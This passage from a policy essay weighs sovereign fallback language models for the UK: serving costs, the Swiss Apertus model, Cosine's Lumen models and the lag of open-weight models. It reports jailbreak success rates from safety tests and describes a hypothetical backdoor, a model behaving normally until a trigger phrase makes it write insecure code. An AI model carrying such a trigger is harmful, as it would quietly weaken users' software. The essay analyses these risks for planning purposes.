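Suppose a million public workers each use 20,000 tokens a day, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, for a total of 20 billion a day. The number of chips needed depends heavily on their speed, and 1,000 tokens a second per chip is a reasonable assumption. Running a model takes about a third of the calculations per token that training does, so at the Swiss training speed a chip could read some 2,200 tokens a second. Writing is slower because the chip has to go through all the weights again for each new token.

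If each chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, 231 chips would be enough for people working evenly around the clock. If people do all their work in eight hours, they would need 694 chips, or about 1,400 if the busiest moments are twice the average. At 500 tokens a second, the 1,400 would double to about 2,800.

At Isambard-AI's cost per chip-hour, using a quarter of the machine to serve a million people would cost about £14 million a year. Running the model for a year would cost more than the machine time to train it once. Keeping the fallback idle would save some electricity but little else, because most of the money goes on the machines.

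A government could manage with far fewer chips if it ran only the jobs that cannot wait. If about 200 NHS trusts each write 50,000 discharge letters a year, at 3,000 tokens a letter, they use 30 billion tokens a year, as many as the million workers would use in a day and a half. One chip could handle that load on average, though covering busy hours and keeping spares at another site might take a couple of dozen. But an AI agent working through a large computer program can use 20,000 tokens within minutes, so a few thousand agents could need more chips than the million workers.

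McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe building Isambard-AI in a car park on the edge of Bristol, with a power limit of five megawatts. The other site is important because if Isambard-AI were the country's only fallback, a local power cut would disable it, even though a foreign government could not.

### Apertus and Lumen Sovereign

Apertus shows that a publicly funded group can build a model of this size. Besides the weights, the Swiss team published the training code, intermediate versions and the programs that rebuild the training data. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including copies made before the owners opted out. They also used a training method that makes the model much less likely to repeat its training text word for word, which would be useful if Britain ever wanted to train a model on patients' records. About 40% of the text is in languages other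 than English, of which there are more than 1,800, though a British team would presumably use more English.

By the team's account, Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and sometimes beat models whose developers release only the weights. The safety tests compared it with models including Meta's Llama 3.3, from 2024, but no frontier model. They showed that building a model at home does not automatically make it safer. When testers tried jailbreaks written by people, Apertus gave harmful answers 36% of the time, compared with 42% for Llama 3.3 and only 10% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a Chinese model of about the same size. Apertus was also worse at recognising implicitly toxic text than every open-weight model in the comparison.

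Apertus also works only with text, so it could not read an X-ray or a photograph of a handwritten chart. Hernández-Cano and colleagues advise against using it for real work without extensive adaptation and more testing. Their report came out with the model and has no figures on uptake. Apertus is better evidence that a country can train such a model than that anyone will want to use it, at least until hospitals or ministries rely on it for daily work.

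Britain's closest equivalent is Lumen Sovereign, a model that Cosine, one of the first companies in the Sovereign AI Fund, announced on 8 June 2026. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) states that 13 partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, signed a memorandum of understanding to help define the model's uses, security and governance, but it mentions no orders. In *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026), LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, likewise promises only to take part in the design phase. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* describes a "UK-only frontier model" with some of the country's biggest banks and defence firms signed up, which is a stronger claim than Cosine's announcement supports.

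Cosine also does not plan to train the model from scratch. It is enlarging an existing "known-good" design, with a budget of 500,000 chip-hours. It calls the work "continual pre-training", which normally means further training of weights that somebody else has trained. The design is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives a planned size of a trillion parameters, with 49.2 billion active at a time. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the budget allows 7.2 × 10^23 calculations. Even with nothing kept back for later training, that is enough to train a model of that shape on about 2.4 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus.

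Cosine does not name the starting model. If it is foreign, the claim that Lumen Sovereign "will be trained entirely on UK soil" is true only of the British part of its training. It could still be a good fallback, because customers could run it on their own machines with no outside connection. But it would need a lot of memory, because even inactive experts have to stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters would need at least 11 of Isambard-AI's chips, while Apertus needs one.

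When Cosine published *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) on 1 July, it was still collecting ideas and aimed to finish by the end of the year. Under its current roadmap, coalition members are due to try the model in the last quarter of 2026, with a commercial launch in early 2027. On 26 November, Covill's *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors* (2026) still described the model as in training, so it has no test results or customers yet. The planned training leans towards software, with about a third of the compute for programming and the rest for jobs such as security testing, money-laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials. A hospital would have to test for itself how well the model writes letters.

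### How far behind open-weight models are

A fallback can be worse than the model it replaces, but a hospital would want to know how much worse. The latest measurements of the gap between the best open-weight and best closed models vary by subject. The research group Epoch AI collects its own measurements in *Open-weight models*.

| What the test covers | How far open-weight models lag | Who measured it |
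|---|---|---|
| Cyber security, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Working out furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber security, August 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The AISI figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can end up in the training text. A hospital's own letters are more like a private test, so the hospital should probably expect the longer lag.

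A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from 17 June. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind the best would have scored about 44%.

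Still, Britain had a good substitute for Fable 5 soon after it regained access to the model. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and beat Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, on 30. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the results probably overstate K3's ability.

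None of these gaps applies to a British model with 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 40 times that size. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. So a small model could be useful, but the ones that matched those earlier models came from the world's best developers.

Compute alone does not explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than a British Apertus would need. GPT-5 took perhaps ten times as many, though that estimate is speculative. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, took over three times as many as Kimi K2.5 but scores far lower on Epoch AI's index, at 126 against 148. Developers have since learned to choose better text, use the experts within a model efficiently and train models for longer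 after the first stage. Isambard-AI is powerful enough to train something like Kimi K2.5. The main things Britain would lack are Moonshot's data and experience.

Williamson's institute had studied this kind of progress before he arrived. In April 2026 CETaS published a report on 15 approaches that could improve AI without simply making models larger, including new designs, training methods and chips. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) summarises the report's main finding, that gains would probably come from combining several of these approaches, especially in later training, tool use and the design of the system around a model. For example, a hospital might get safer letters by having a small model look up each drug in an official database than by buying a larger model that has memorised more doses.

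This partly supports Williamson's hope of being ambitious without copying the frontier labs. But CETaS also expected access to large-scale compute to remain a key difference between countries, and thought automated AI research could greatly speed up the search for new methods. The countries with the most compute could then also find the best alternatives to it.

The April report's four recommendations were to monitor new approaches, develop skills, provide secure places to test AI and shared access to new hardware, and speed up adoption. They did not include a national model, which appeared in the roadmap seven months later. The two documents are compatible, but the report's call for "strategic agility" is a reason not to settle the model's details too early. If officials fix a design in early 2027 for a build at the end of the year, it could be out of date before training starts.

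### Which jobs a weaker model could do

Drafting discharge letters is close to the ideal job for a weaker model, because the facts are already in the notes, the output is short, and a doctor reads every draft. Summarising a meeting, sorting complaints and turning a benefits letter into plain English are similar tasks. Whether a model is good enough depends on how often it leaves something out or makes something up, which a hospital can measure.

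A model that is weaker overall can still be better at a narrow job. Cosine's current product, Lumen Outpost, is a coding model for old and unusual programming languages, among other things, and many government computer systems still run on old languages. On Cosine's own test of these languages, published in its *Lumen Outpost*, the model scored 53.9%, ahead of 47.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cosine sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the unmodified Chinese model on which Lumen Outpost is built scored 48.3%, about the same as GPT-5.5, and Cosine's extra training added nearly six points.

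It is much harder to hand network defence to a weaker model, because attackers can choose which model they use. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 and keep using it whatever the US government orders. If a British security team lost its frontier model and fell back on something like Apertus, it would probably be weaker than its attackers. The team should keep the strongest open-weight model it can run, even if that model is Chinese and needs dozens of chips.

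A weaker model also falls further behind on long jobs than on short ones. In a hypothetical example, one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. If an agent has to complete 50 steps with nobody checking, the better model finishes without an error about 61% of the time and the weaker one about 22%. An organisation could still use the weaker model as its fallback, but it would have to bring people back to check each stage.

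### Building a model or adapting someone else's

Lumen Outpost is British only in a limited sense. Cosine's *Lumen Outpost* (2026) states that the model is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 that Cosine trained further on its own data. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Cosine's version is dated 27 April. Cosine must have had its data ready, but a week is too short to train such a model from scratch.

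| | Training from scratch, at Apertus's size | Enlarging an existing model, as Cosine plans | Light adaptation, as with Lumen Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | About 9 million chip-hours | 500,000 chip-hours | Unpublished, probably far less |
| Cost at Isambard-AI's rate | £10 million | £0.6 million | Probably less |
| Who chose most of the text | The British team | The original developer | The original developer |
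| Licence | Britain's to write | Depends on the original | Depends on the original |
| Time needed | A year or more, with preparation | Months | As little as a week |

The cost of building a model from scratch matters more for later models than for the first. A developer that adapts existing models can start again from the best open-weight model available each time, but one that builds its own has to pay for a new training run.

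Building a model rather than adapting an existing one makes little difference to everyday control, since engineers who hold the weights can change either. But building gives a British team more control over the training material. It could include more NHS guidance and British law, leave out material it distrusts, and return to an earlier stage of training if something went wrong. A team adapting an existing model could also add NHS guidance, but it couldn't be as confident of removing unwanted material.

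The best argument for building a British model is that existing open-weight models may have hidden flaws. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of these models often reveal very little about their training text beyond its size. A developer, or someone who tampered with that text, could have trained the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then write insecure code. Checking 1,000 letters would not reveal this unless one of them contained the phrase, and further training might not remove it. Cutting the machine off from the internet would stop it from sending secrets abroad but not from giving bad answers.

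How serious this risk is depends on what the model is used for. A doctor would probably notice a strange dose in a letter, but a subtle weakness in defence software could go unnoticed for years. Building the model in Britain would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the training text would still come mostly from the open web, where anyone can plant something. A person reading day and night would need over 80,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens, so a British team would have to rely on programs to filter them, as everyone else does.

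Licences have become a bigger problem during 2026 for companies that adapt existing models. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, but three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a noncommercial licence. Companies that want to adapt K3 or run it for others now have to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, cites an argument by Kevin Xu and Graham Webster that such contracts would make it easier for the US government to act against American firms that use Chinese models. A British supplier would face a similar problem if the British government came under pressure to act against firms in the UK that use them. The supplier could keep using Kimi K2.6 under its existing licence, but it might not be able to move to a newer Moonshot model.

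Britain could also start from Apertus. The Swiss team released it under a permissive licence, with code for rebuilding its training data and versions saved partway through training, so British engineers could inspect the text, resume from an earlier point and add what they wanted. A million chip-hours, the most that Sovereign AI offers one company, would be enough to train it on roughly another 1.7 trillion tokens by the Swiss team's realistic estimate, or 2.6 trillion if nothing interrupted the run. The result would still be weaker than an adapted Kimi at most tasks, but it may suit an organisation that only needs letters and summaries and cannot accept a model of unknown origin.
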